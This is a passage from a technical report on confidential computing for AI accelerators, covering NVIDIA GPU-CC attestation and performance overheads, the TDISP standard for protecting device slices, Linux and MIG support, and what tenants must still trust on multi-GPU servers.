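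If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report has 64 measurement records, including measurements of the firewall, the debugging settings and the firmware's signatures. The verifier downloads the expected values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

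A tenant should release its secrets only after these checks. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together. The customer can then send the CVM the key to an encrypted model. Until then, the operator can store and copy the model's files but can't read the weights. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual prompts.

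### Copying data through a staging buffer

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, because the processor blocks all devices from it. Data therefore passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all reach. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts the prompt and puts the encrypted copy in the buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches it by DMA, checks the tag and decrypts the prompt into protected memory. The answer returns by the same route. Programs and commands need similar protection, since a host that could change them could make the GPU produce false results.

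Data is no longer encrypted once it is inside an H100, so the compute units can use it at full speed, and only the firewall keeps the host out. Someone who opened the chip package and probed its memory might still read the data, but NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from GPU-CC's threat model. Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory as firewalled but unencrypted.

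### Erasure and the power to reset

A reset erases the GPU's memory and keys, whatever mode the GPU was in or enters next. The firmware does this before it reopens the connection to the host, so a tenant no longer depends on the operator to clear its data. If the CVM shuts down without a reset, the GPU stays locked until the host performs one.

The same rule makes a driver failure harder to recover from. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), once the driver unloads, the GPU must be reset and erased before it can set up a new session. NVIDIA therefore recommends a setting that keeps the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

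The host can still reset the GPU because the operator has to recover a device that hangs and prepare it for the next customer, even if the current tenant doesn't cooperate. Removing this power would achieve little, since the operator can always turn the server off. NVIDIA excludes protection against denial of service by the host from GPU-CC's goals. GPU-CC changes the result of a reset so that the host gains no data, although the tenant still loses its unsaved work.

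After a reset, the tenant has to check the GPU again and reload its model. Both add to the restart time R in the earlier reset calculation.

| Protection | What the host can no longer do | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Run altered firmware on the GPU | Prevent the GPU from starting |
| Firewall | Read or change protected memory and most registers | Read a few registers; reset the GPU |
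| Key exchange and encrypted copies | Read or alter the contents of protected messages | Delay or block messages; see their timing and size |
| Attestation | Pass off a false or unprotected GPU as a confidential one | Choose the mode; refuse to provide a GPU |
| Erasure at reset | Recover the tenant's data from the GPU afterwards | Trigger a reset at any time |

### What a host can still see

Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested these protections on an H100 and presented their study at the MLSys 2026 conference. They acted as a hostile host and scanned a 16 MB window through which the host normally reaches the GPU's registers, checking about 4.2 million four-byte fields.

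With GPU-CC off, 7.94% of the fields, or about 333,000, returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 still returned a value, so the firewall hides nearly everything. NVIDIA has not published what the remaining fields are for, and the researchers could not determine whether any of them is sensitive. A zero could mean either that the register is hidden or that the address has no register. The scan only read the fields, so it doesn't show which of them the host could still write to.

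The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what the drivers did, and inspected the shared memory from the host's side. On the route that carries management commands to the GSP, the message contents were encrypted, but the surrounding information was readable, including each message's position in the queue, sequence number and number of parts. An attacker can sometimes tell from the number of parts what kind of command the driver has sent.

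This information is fairly easy to find in a server's memory. An address table lists it, and that table always starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page, with its own address as the first entry. An attacker can check the start of each page for a number equal to that page's address. The researchers' CVM had 64 GB of memory, so a full search would need only about 17 million checks.

An attacker could also change the queue's pointers, which mark the next message to read or write. The researchers argue that this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, even though the attacker can't change the commands themselves. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the messages.

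Other routes leaked less. Transfers of 4,096 bytes through the GSP took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer, so a host could learn something about their size. When the driver frees memory, it sends signed commands to erase it. The host can read these commands but not alter them, though it can tamper with the signal that reports their completion. A false signal might make the driver reuse memory too early within the same session, but the reset between tenants would still erase that memory before another customer could use it.

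The host may be able to learn more from ordinary traffic, though the study did not test this. Language-model software often copies the new token back to the CPU after each step. The host could probably estimate the length of an answer by watching the staging buffer, much as a neighbour did through memory barriers on MIG.

### The limits of testing closed firmware

The route for CUDA programs matters most because it carries model weights, prompts and answers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues understood this route least, since NVIDIA publishes neither the CUDA driver's source code nor the GPU's firmware. They saw the driver obtain keys and call encryption functions in the OpenSSL library, and from this they inferred how it probably protects data. They could not confirm that it encrypts everything that needs protection.

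A later measurement supports part of their inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a CVM and monitored OpenSSL's decryption function. The function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 GiB in total, enough to account for the whole copy. The large transfers in that direction were therefore almost certainly encrypted, but the measurement doesn't show how GPU-CC protects small items such as the settings for each kernel.

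Even the division of work inside the GPU is partly unknown. NVIDIA said in a talk that the FSP handles attestation, but its patents assign that job to SEC2. This makes little difference to the tenant, which has to trust both. Attestation can confirm that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA approved, but outsiders can't examine what that firmware does.

### Why computation is fast and copying is slow

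Yin and Wang measured how much GPU-CC slows a B300, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. Multiplying large matrices, the main work of a neural network, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. But language-model serving lost roughly 13–27% of its throughput in their main tests, because the software keeps exchanging data with the CPU.

With GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) on, the speed of copying from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55.48 to 11.26 GB per second. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, take up 59 GiB (about 63.4 GB), so copying them would take about 5.6 seconds instead of 1.1. The extra 4.5 seconds would matter little for a service that loads a model once a day, but the slowdown would matter for one that constantly moves data in and out of the GPU.

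Programs usually hide copying time by placing copies in separate queues, called streams, so that the copies can overlap, and by continuing with other work in the meantime. Under GPU-CC, copies from the same CUDA context share a small set of secure channels and have to wait for each other. When Yin and Wang increased the number of streams from one to 16, the average time for a tiny copy stayed at about 40 microseconds with GPU-CC on, but fell from 17 to 13 microseconds with it off. With GPU-CC on, copies that should have run in the background also made the CPU program wait until they finished.

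Using more contexts raises the total copy speed because they can copy in parallel. On an RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell card, total speed rose from about 5 GB per second with one context to about 35 GB per second with 24. But contexts are slow to create, and according to NVIDIA's operations guide, the number of secure channels available limits how many contexts a system can have.

The CPU's encryption speed is only part of the explanation. Turning off the processor's encryption instructions cut the copying speed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second, so encryption matters. But turning off only the widest, fastest versions of those instructions reduced it by only 3.4%, which suggests that the secure channels were already the tighter limit. Asad and Grunseid found that, with a single context, only about one CPU core encrypted data at a time for each GPU, however many threads the program used.

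The fixed overhead of each copy is less certain. Yin and Wang estimate it at about 330 microseconds, but they inferred this from timings in the CVM and did not trace the hardware. Asad and Grunseid copied 1 MB in about 140 microseconds in total, at 7.21 GB per second. The overhead probably depends on how the program prepares the copy. In Yin and Wang's measurements, copies that needed newly allocated memory became 44 times slower, while copies into existing memory took only 1.2 times as long.

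### How much serving speed can software recover?

The throughput loss depends heavily on the workload. In Yin and Wang's tests, a service with a low, fixed rate of requests lost 1.1%, because its copies had plenty of time to finish. Two dense models, which use all their weights for every token, lost 13.0% and 14.2%. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, lost 24.7% and 27.6%. The mixture-of-experts models need more small exchanges with the CPU at each step.

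The delay was worst when the service restored a saved KV cache, the intermediate results that let a model continue without reprocessing earlier text. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Each request restored about 1.1 GiB, and the lower copying speed alone would add only about 84 milliseconds, so most of the delay must have had another cause, most likely copies waiting for each other.

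Yin and Wang recovered much of the loss by changing one setting in vLLM, a common program for serving language models. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it copies out the results of the last one. This normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but under GPU-CC it cost about 4, because the copies couldn't overlap. In one test, turning the feature off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without GPU-CC. The share of the loss recovered was

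(4,104 − 3,550) / (4,522 − 3,550) = 57%.

The same change brought the wait for the KV cache down to 413 milliseconds, almost its normal level. In another set of runs, it recovered only about 22% of the loss with 128 simultaneous requests, and none with 512.

A more elaborate change let a separate CPU thread wait for the copies while the main program continued. With 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without GPU-CC. *The Serialized Bridge* describes this as closing up to 92% of the gap, but its figures show throughput reaching 92% of normal, which closes about half of the gap. The researchers did not repeat this test on the B300, but a similar change on an H200 improved throughput by 6–7%.

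Preparing several contexts in advance and copying through all of them also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. GPU-CC was on for both measurements, so the difference reflects better loading software, not the overhead of encryption. A tenant whose GPU has just been reset would get service back more than four and a half minutes sooner.

These results warrant some caution because Yin and Wang work for Phala, a confidential-computing company, and many of their B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware that they have since returned. The large effects, such as the fivefold drop in copying speed, are unlikely to be due to chance. An H200 showed a similar drop, from 55.32 to 10.03 GB per second. The exact percentages for serving and recovery are less reliable.

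### Why other tests found smaller or larger losses

In NVIDIA's own test on B300 GPUs, GPU-CC reduced throughput by 1.0–7.5%. The test used a large mixture-of-experts model and SGLang, another serving program, with changes that reduce GPU-CC's effect on performance. The average loss was about 3.9%, and only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, another company with an interest in the technology, found losses of about 1–3% on well-configured B200 GPUs. They point to a different overhead, the roughly 12 microseconds that GPU-CC adds each time the CPU submits a kernel to the GPU. A simulated language model that submitted 181 kernels separately for each step ran 2.41 times slower under GPU-CC. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, called a CUDA graph, the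 slowdown was 4%.

Yin and Wang's test already used CUDA graphs, which may explain why copying mattered more in their test. They also found that running without graphs slowed the GPU just as much with GPU-CC off as with it on, which is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's result. The two teams used different GPUs and software, so a customer should measure its own workload before relying on either explanation.

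| Test | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Dense models, default vLLM settings | 13.0–14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Mixture-of-experts models, default vLLM settings | 24.7–27.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Mixture-of-experts model, modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One GPU, modified SGLang with CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One GPU, standard SGLang without CUDA graphs | 35–39% |
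| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The slowdown in training comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which a tenant with one GPU doesn't have. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, GPU-CC did not increase energy use, and it reserved a fixed 700 MB of GPU memory.

Faster GPUs can increase the relative loss because they shorten the calculations but not the copying. With the same model and similar software, serving lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300. Letting the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCI Express link would remove the staging buffer and much of this loss. Blackwell's hardware is meant to support this, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still uses staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

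## Can a single slice be closed to its own controller?

The published TDISP standard describes how to close a single slice to its own controller. Linux supports only part of it so far, and NVIDIA's documented confidential computing modes cover only whole GPUs.

GPU-CC avoids the hardest part of the problem by giving one confidential virtual machine (CVM) the whole GPU, so no driver on the host has to manage the device while the tenant works. But a slice's virtual function (VF) belongs to a device that the physical function (PF) driver still manages for every tenant. That driver could command the device to copy the slice's memory even if the slice's traffic is encrypted, so the device itself has to reject some of the PF driver's commands while carrying out the rest.

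### How TDISP divides the work

PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express, introduced the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) as an optional extension of the standard. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected domain such as a CVM. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) explains the extension to chip designers. TDISP treats each VF as a unit that a tenant can admit to its CVM, and it forbids the PF from tampering with the confidentiality or integrity features of its VFs. The rule does not cover availability, so the PF can still slow, stop or remove a VF.

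Under TDISP, the host still creates the VFs, divides the device's resources and assigns each VF to a machine. The tenant's CVM decides whether to trust the VF it receives.

Two trusted components enforce that decision. The TEE security manager (TSM) is part of the server, and the host can send it requests but can't control it. A separate secure processor acts as the TSM on AMD servers, while Intel servers use the TDX module, which is protected firmware that runs on the CPU. The device security manager (DSM) enforces the rules inside the device, including against the PF's own driver. A comment in the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* calls the DSM the "ultimate arbiter" of a function's security state.

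The TSM normally reaches the DSM through a mailbox in the device's PF, which the host controls. The two managers therefore set up an encrypted session. The host can delay or drop their messages but can't read or change them.

TDISP also relies on two older extensions of PCI Express. One lets the device prove its identity with certificates and signed measurements, much as a GPU does under GPU-CC. The other, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects packets on the link with AES-GCM in hardware. An IDE stream can cover a single direct connection, in which case it fails to start if an attacker has inserted a switch. It can also run through switches, which forward the packets but cannot decrypt them.

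### The four states of a VF

Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a virtual function (VF) is in one of four states: unlocked, locked, running or error. In *PCI/TSM*, Dan Williams proposed the Linux code that lets a confidential virtual machine (CVM) move a VF between these states.

| State | Security settings | Access to the CVM's private memory | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
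| Unlocked | The host can change them | No | Locked, at the tenant's request |
| Locked | A change causes an error | No | Running, if the tenant accepts the VF; otherwise unlocked or error |
| Running | A change causes an error | Yes | Unlocked or error |
| Error | The tenant can no longer rely on its checks | No | Unlocked, after which admission starts again |

The T bit marks a packet as trusted. A device needs trusted packets to reach a CVM's private memory, and a VF may send and receive them only while it is running.

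The locked state lets the tenant inspect a VF while its settings can't change. Without it, the host could show the tenant a safe configuration, then alter it just before the tenant starts work. Linux also requires the tenant to detach the VF's driver before locking, accepting or unlocking the VF. This is a simple way to ensure that no earlier DMA transfer is still in progress when the VF gains access to private memory.

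### Admitting one VF

Suppose an operator wants to give one VF of an accelerator to a tenant's CVM. Based on the Linux code and AMD's patches, the process would go as follows:

1. The host asks the TSM to connect to the device. The TSM authenticates the device, opens the encrypted session with the DSM and sets up link encryption. One connection serves the PF and all its VFs.
2. The PF driver creates the VF and gives it resources. The host assigns the VF to the CVM and asks the TSM to bind them.
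3. The tenant's operating system finds the VF and asks the TSM to lock it. The DSM checks that the VF's settings are secure, and from then on any change to them causes an error.
4. The tenant requests a report on the VF, which includes its register regions, together with the device's certificates and measurements. The Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* has a channel for such requests.
5. If everything is in order, the tenant accepts the VF. The VF starts running, and the server's IOMMU lets its trusted packets into the CVM's private memory.
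6. The tenant loads the device's driver. Data now moves directly between the VF and private memory, without GPU-CC's staging buffer.

The tenant can easily skip the check in step 4. In Kardashevskiy's patches for AMD servers (*PCI/TSM*, 2026), the tenant locks a VF by writing to one file and accepts it by writing "1" to another. Williams's patch leaves the policy for accepting a VF to later work. A tenant that automatically accepts every VF gets an encrypted connection, but the device may have outdated or vulnerable firmware.

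### Three attacks by a hostile PF driver

Once the VF is running, a hostile PF driver might try to change one of its locked settings, for example by mapping part of its memory into another VF. According to Solomon, a device has to protect its own registers for memory mapping, caching and DMA as well as the standard PCI Express settings. The DSM should respond to the change by putting the VF into the error state. The tenant's job then fails, but the host learns nothing from it. Because the device must report tampering to the CVM, the tenant can tell the attack from an ordinary crash. The host can probably still change settings that affect only speed, such as the length of a VF's turn, since the operator needs them to balance the load.

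The driver could also reset the VF. A running VF can only become unlocked or go into error, so a reset has to end in one of those states. The tenant loses its unsaved work and has to lock, check and accept the VF again before using it. To protect the tenant's data, the DSM must erase the slice's memory, or keep it closed, before the PF can use that memory again. If the device released the memory first, the host could read a tenant's model by resetting the VF. Accepting the VF again without repeating the checks would also be unsafe, because the host may have changed the VF's settings in the meantime.

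Finally, the driver could try to read the slice's memory, perhaps with the copying method that Intel's driver uses for migration. The DSM has to block the copy. The tenant probably wouldn't notice a failed read, because it changes none of the tenant's settings and doesn't interrupt its work. The tenant wouldn't notice a successful read either, so it can't test this protection from inside its CVM. It has to rely on the manufacturer's design and on researchers who attack the device from the host's side.

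### Trust moves into the device

With TDISP, the tenant no longer has to trust the PF driver for confidentiality and integrity, but must trust the DSM's firmware and hardware. Solomon, whose company sells components for building TDISP devices, warns that a secure environment for the DSM may be new to many chip designers. Dan Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, expects each device's DSM to have its own "idiosyncratic behaviors and requirements". Two accelerators that support TDISP may therefore not protect their slices equally well.

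An accelerator's DSM has a particularly difficult job because the accelerator may hold a tenant's model in its own memory for days, whereas a network card mostly passes data through. The DSM has to close every route to that memory, including copy engines, debugging ports, address windows and the state that the device saves when it switches between VFs. GPU-CC can do much of this with one firewall around almost the whole GPU. With slices, the device has to control access separately for each tenant, and the PF still needs access to some of the same hardware.

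Some firmware bugs also become more serious under TDISP, where the operator is a possible attacker. AMD's CVE-2025-0034, for example, is a flaw in a command that normally comes from the operator's side, so it matters little to a tenant who trusts the operator. Under TDISP, a bug of this kind could let the PF driver bypass the DSM.

TDISP does not stop side channels between slices either, and a hostile host is well placed to use them. Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey of trusted execution designs, that an attacker who controls the system software also has all the powers of a neighbouring tenant. The host can put its own virtual machine in the next slice. If the slices take turns, it may also be able to shorten the turns and so get more frequent readings in an attack like the one Jin and colleagues carried out through the TLB.

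### Moving a protected slice

Migration by a PF driver, as on Intel's GPUs, requires the access to a slice's memory that TDISP forbids. The tenant's trust also doesn't transfer to the new device, because the tenant checked only the original accelerator, and the session keys and encrypted link belong to that accelerator. The VF on the new server starts unlocked, on hardware the tenant has never checked.

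A simple alternative is to unplug the VF before the move. The tenant copies the data it needs into its CVM's private memory, detaches the driver and unlocks the VF. The CVM then moves without an accelerator, and the tenant admits a new VF on the other server. *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024) includes a sequence for plugging a protected VF into a running machine, which could be the last step of such a move.

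Unplugging requires the tenant's cooperation and stops the tenant's work on the accelerator until the saved data has crossed the network. A language model service could send less data by dropping the model weights and reloading them after the move, but it would have to save or recompute any unfinished answers.

A device could make migration smoother by encrypting the slice. The old DSM would encrypt the memory and the record of the VF's work with a key that only the new DSM could obtain, and only after the tenant or a trusted component had checked the new device. The host would carry the encrypted copy. Each copy would also have to be usable only once, since the host could otherwise restore an old copy or start two copies of the same job. Both DSMs would have to support the same format, which is difficult even between two generations of one manufacturer's products.

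### Support in Linux and in processors

Kardashevskiy lists four phases of Linux support for TDISP: link encryption, the steps for locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory and protected registers, and device attestation. The list does not include live migration.

Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, covers mainly link encryption. According to a summary of the merged changes, the kernel gained a shared core for TDISP, an AMD driver that sets up link encryption, and only a skeleton for binding devices to CVMs. The encryption protects data on the wire against someone who taps the link. Williams planned the release without confidential device assignment, so a device still can't use a CVM's private memory and has to exchange data through memory that the host can read. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026) therefore overstates what the release does when it states that the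 new encryption prevents the host's operating system from snooping on DMA traffic.

AMD's technology for trusted devices, SEV-TIO, extends the SEV-SNP protection of its CVMs. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy, an AMD engineer, proposed patches for the locking and accepting steps. The patches also stop Linux from forcing an accepted device to use staging buffers.

Intel's equivalent, TDX Connect, is further behind in Linux. Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption in March and aimed for version 7.1, a schedule Xu called "quite aggressive". The patches missed that version. They build on a virtual device that Linux merged only in June, for version 7.2, according to the change log for this part of the kernel, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/virt/coco, branch v7.2-rc5* (Linux kernel, 2026). Through mid-July, the log lists work on updating the TDX module but no link encryption for TDX Connect.

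Arm's protected virtual machines use its Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA). An Arm engineer helped write the shared Linux code for locking and accepting devices, but according to a comment in the same log, Arm's CCA implementation was not yet in the kernel in spring 2026.

Standard Linux probably still doesn't give devices direct access to private memory, which requires changes to KVM, Linux's hypervisor. The most recent evidence is Phoronix's *AMD EPYC Zen 6 PML Support, ARM64 On s390 Merged For Linux 7.4*, which covers KVM changes. It mentions more work on Arm's confidential computing but no trusted device assignment for any processor.

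| Technology | In standard Linux | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | Link encryption, since 6.19 | Locking and accepting a device |
| Intel TDX Connect | A virtual device for managing the TDX module, since 7.2 | Link encryption |
| Arm CCA | Some confidential computing work, as of 7.4 | Shared code for locking and accepting a device |

A cloud company can run AMD's and Intel's published patches, or its own software, without waiting for standard Linux, but it then has to maintain code that may still change. Its customers would also need compatible software in their CVMs.

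### TDISP on a whole GPU

A device that supports TDISP does not necessarily protect individual slices. The Linux kernel allows an operator to assign either a PF or a VF to a CVM. Assigning the PF of an undivided GPU gives one tenant the whole device, so the DSM doesn't have to protect any VFs from that PF.

NVIDIA plans to use TDISP in this way. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an alternative to staging buffers on Blackwell GPUs if the CPU, firmware and driver also support it. Any switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to pass on IDE traffic. However, elsewhere in the white paper they write that this option will come "in the future". Both of the paper's Blackwell modes assign whole GPUs, and a footnote states that virtual machines do not share them.

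More recent products protect larger units. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential containers require the operator to configure every GPU on a server for confidential computing. A CVM that uses several GPUs must receive all the GPUs on the server. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, lists protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for Blackwell servers with NVLink. NVIDIA's Rubin platform extends the protected environment to an entire rack.

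Super Protocol also reports that NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems will support confidential bare metal, announced in October 2026. The tenant builds and secures all the software, including the host's operating system. Because the tenant runs the host, it doesn't have to trust the operator's driver, but this suits only customers who can use and manage an entire system.

### Is MIG available with GPU-CC?

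Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) would be the natural basis for confidential slices on NVIDIA's hardware because it already divides the chip itself. NVIDIA planned to support confidential computing with MIG on the H100. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA released drivers for confidential computing on one GPU in February 2024 and on several GPUs in February 2025, but had not released one for MIG.

There is still no good evidence that MIG and confidential computing work together. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that a GPU rejected MIG as unsupported once confidential computing was on, and a reply confirmed that the combination "is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's newer white paper no longer included the case of several tenants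 on one GPU. Another user guessed that the hardware might support it but had not tried it.

A customer should treat MIG with GPU-CC as unavailable unless the operator can demonstrate it and provide an attestation report for the individual slice. NVIDIA's white paper lists no MIG mode among the supported modes, and the feature summary in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describes passing a whole GPU through to a CVM. However, the company's MIG product page says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate each instance with confidential computing.

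To close a single slice to its own controller, NVIDIA would have to change more than the driver's list of permitted settings. GPU-CC erases a tenant's data by resetting the whole GPU, which would interrupt every other tenant on a shared GPU. Each slice would need its own erasure, encryption keys and attestation report, as well as a firewall against the host and the other slices. Some component outside the tenants' CVMs would also have to create the slices, and the GPU would have to block that component from accessing the slices.

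Without confidential slices, small tenants have to rent more hardware than they need. Seven tenants who could share one GPU under MIG need seven GPUs if each wants the protection of GPU-CC.

### Research designs

Schneider and colleagues divide the problem of using a device securely into establishing a trusted path to the device and building a trusted architecture inside it. A protected slice needs both. *ACAI*, a research system from ETH Zurich, mainly addresses the path.

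*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) is designed to let CVMs on Arm processors use existing GPUs and other accelerators without hardware changes. Arm's CCA normally prevents such devices from reaching a CVM's memory. ACAI sets up a memory region shared by the CVM and its accelerator. It changes the CPU's access rules so that the host's software can't read the region, and controls the IOMMU's tables so that no other accelerator can reach it. Encryption on the PCI Express link protects the data in transit.

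The design enforces several rules that would also suit slices. Each accelerator has an unforgeable identity and belongs to exactly one CVM. The accelerator and its CVM must use the same physical memory for their shared region, and the shared regions of different accelerators may not overlap.

Direct access greatly reduced overhead. A conventional design, in which software encrypts the data and copies it through public memory, needs three copies and four rounds of encryption or decryption per transfer. ACAI needs one copy and two rounds, both in hardware. The researchers measured an average overhead of 49 times for the conventional design and 0.7 times for ACAI. They used a simulator because no production processor supported CCA at the time, so the size of the gap is more informative than the exact numbers.

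ACAI gives each accelerator to a single CVM, and Sridhara and colleagues leave sharing between tenants to future work. Giving each VF its own identity would extend some of ACAI's rules to slices, but those rules protect only the server's memory, so they can't stop a PF driver from reading a model in the accelerator's memory. The older Graviton design is closer to what a slice needs because it puts the protection inside the GPU.

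The problem is easier for some neural processing units (NPUs), accelerators built for neural networks. NPUs on the same chip as the CPU, such as Arm's Mali NPUs, use the server's main memory instead of having their own. Sridhara and colleagues explain that Arm's existing access checks can protect such an NPU if all its memory traffic passes through them and the device enforces its own access rules. A trusted component could then give each tenant a separate region of memory. The NPU would still have to clear any internal scratch memory between tenants, or it could leak data in the way *LeftoverLocals* demonstrated on GPUs.

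| Design | What one tenant receives | What protects data inside the accelerator | Sharing between tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-CC | One or more whole GPUs | NVIDIA's firewall and firmware | Not supported |
| TDISP | A VF or a whole device | The DSM | Part of the standard, but depends on the device |
| ACAI with a separate accelerator | A whole accelerator | Exclusive use by one CVM | Left to future work |
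| Arm CCA with an NPU on the CPU's chip | Access to the NPU | Access checks on the server's memory | Possible, if the NPU clears its internal memory |

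## What must a tenant still trust after attestation succeeds?

After attestation succeeds, a tenant still has to trust the makers of the CPU and accelerator and anyone who can physically reach the server. A tenant with several linked GPUs may also have to trust the Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's host-side software that decides which GPUs in a server may exchange data over NVSwitch. Every tenant depends on the operator to keep the service running.

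### What a valid report shows

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) and its GPU each produce an attestation report. Intel describes the CVM and GPU as independent protected environments. Checking both reports through one service is more convenient, but it can't show more than the reports contain.

| A valid report shows that | The tenant still doesn't know whether |
|---|---|
| The GPU has a key that NVIDIA certified | The GPU is in the server the tenant is paying for, and who can touch that server |
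| The GPU's firmware matches NVIDIA's expected values | The firmware has flaws |
| GPU-CC was on and debugging was off when the GPU signed the report | The host has since found a way around the protection |
| The CVM started from the expected software, on a CPU with a certified key | Somebody has stolen that key or broken the CPU's protection |

A report on one GPU also leaves out the switches that connect it to other GPUs.

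### How the Fabric Manager connects GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs that constantly exchange data. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, every GPU connects over NVLink to NVSwitch chips, which forward data between GPUs. A B300 server has two of these chips, and each GPU has nine links to each.

A partition is a group of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide (2019), since extended to the B300, explains how an operator sets one up on a shared server. On H100 and newer servers, the hypervisor chooses a partition of the right size, asks the Fabric Manager to activate it, and starts the tenant's virtual machine with those GPUs. Activation programs the switches to block GPUs outside the partition. On a B300 server, a companion program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, writes the switches' routing tables, while the Fabric Manager handles the GPUs' side of the links.

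The operator controls the switches much as it controls the slices of a single accelerator. A B300 server's switches sit behind a bridge device with four physical functions. The Fabric Manager uses two of them to configure the switches, and resetting either one also resets a switch. The other two let an administrator reset switches and turn links between switches on or off.

For shared servers, NVIDIA recommends running the Fabric Manager in a separate service virtual machine, which it describes as trusted. This protects tenants from each other, but the operator creates the service machine and can replace its software. On H100 and newer servers, tenants' GPUs also send packets to the Fabric Manager over NVLink, partly to request changes that suit their work. A hostile tenant could therefore try to attack the Fabric Manager, much as it could try to attack a vGPU manager.

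### Confidential tenants on a B300 server

Yin and Wang tested CVMs with several GPUs on a B300 server, in what they believe were the first public measurements of this arrangement. The Fabric Manager offered 15 fixed partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each, and eight with one each. A tenant that needs three GPUs therefore has to take four. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

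A tenant that splits a model across GPUs can hardly do without NVLink, so it can't easily avoid depending on whoever controls the links. In a CVM with two GPUs, data moved between the GPUs over NVLink at 510 GB per second, about 45 times as fast as a single program could copy data from the CVM to a B300 under GPU-CC. With NVLink off, the GPUs' communication software fell back to an ordinary network protocol, and the rate dropped to about 10 MB per second.

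The researchers also ran two CVMs at once, each with two GPUs. Each CVM saw only its own GPUs, reported that GPU-CC was on, and had no access to the devices that manage the switches. In an earlier test, two CVMs with four GPUs each started side by side and passed GPU attestation, although a software problem kept them from running CUDA programs. A bug in the Fabric Manager prevented the researchers from running work on all eight GPUs. The tests show that an honest operator can keep two confidential tenants apart on the same switches, but the researchers did not test what a hostile operator could do.

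Each tenant could verify its CVM, its GPUs' mode and attestation reports, and whether the links seemed healthy. It could not verify which copy of the Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contained. A tenant could therefore confirm that its GPUs could reach each other, but could not rule out that other GPUs could reach them too.

The danger depends largely on how well the GPUs encrypt their traffic. In the two-GPU test, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. If the GPUs use keys that the host never receives and reject any message that fails its integrity check, a false route should deliver only unreadable data. The host could still cut the links, and might use the amount of traffic to learn when a tenant is busy, much as the NVBleed researchers did on older GPUs. Yin and Wang did not try to bypass the encryption, so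 for now a tenant has to rely on NVIDIA's design.

NVIDIA's nvswitch-audit tool reads the routing tables and counts the links between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or stops. This helps an honest operator catch mistakes, but the tool runs on the operator's side, so a tenant would have to trust the operator's account of the result. According to NVIDIA's guide, the tool doesn't support B200 or B300 servers.

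### How tenants could check the switches

Yin and Wang propose moving the Fabric Manager into a service machine that tenants can attest. A tenant could then check the Fabric Manager's code before using the links, but would also need proof that only this machine controls the switches. Otherwise, a hostile host could show the tenant a genuine Fabric Manager and use a different one to configure the switches.

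Yin and Wang's second proposal is to sign the routing tables. Signatures from the switches would be the most convincing, because a compromised Fabric Manager could sign a false table. The tenant would also need to know if the tables changed later. Yin and Wang expect a protocol like TDISP to help eventually. Its locked state would be well suited to detecting such changes, because any change to a locked setting causes an error.

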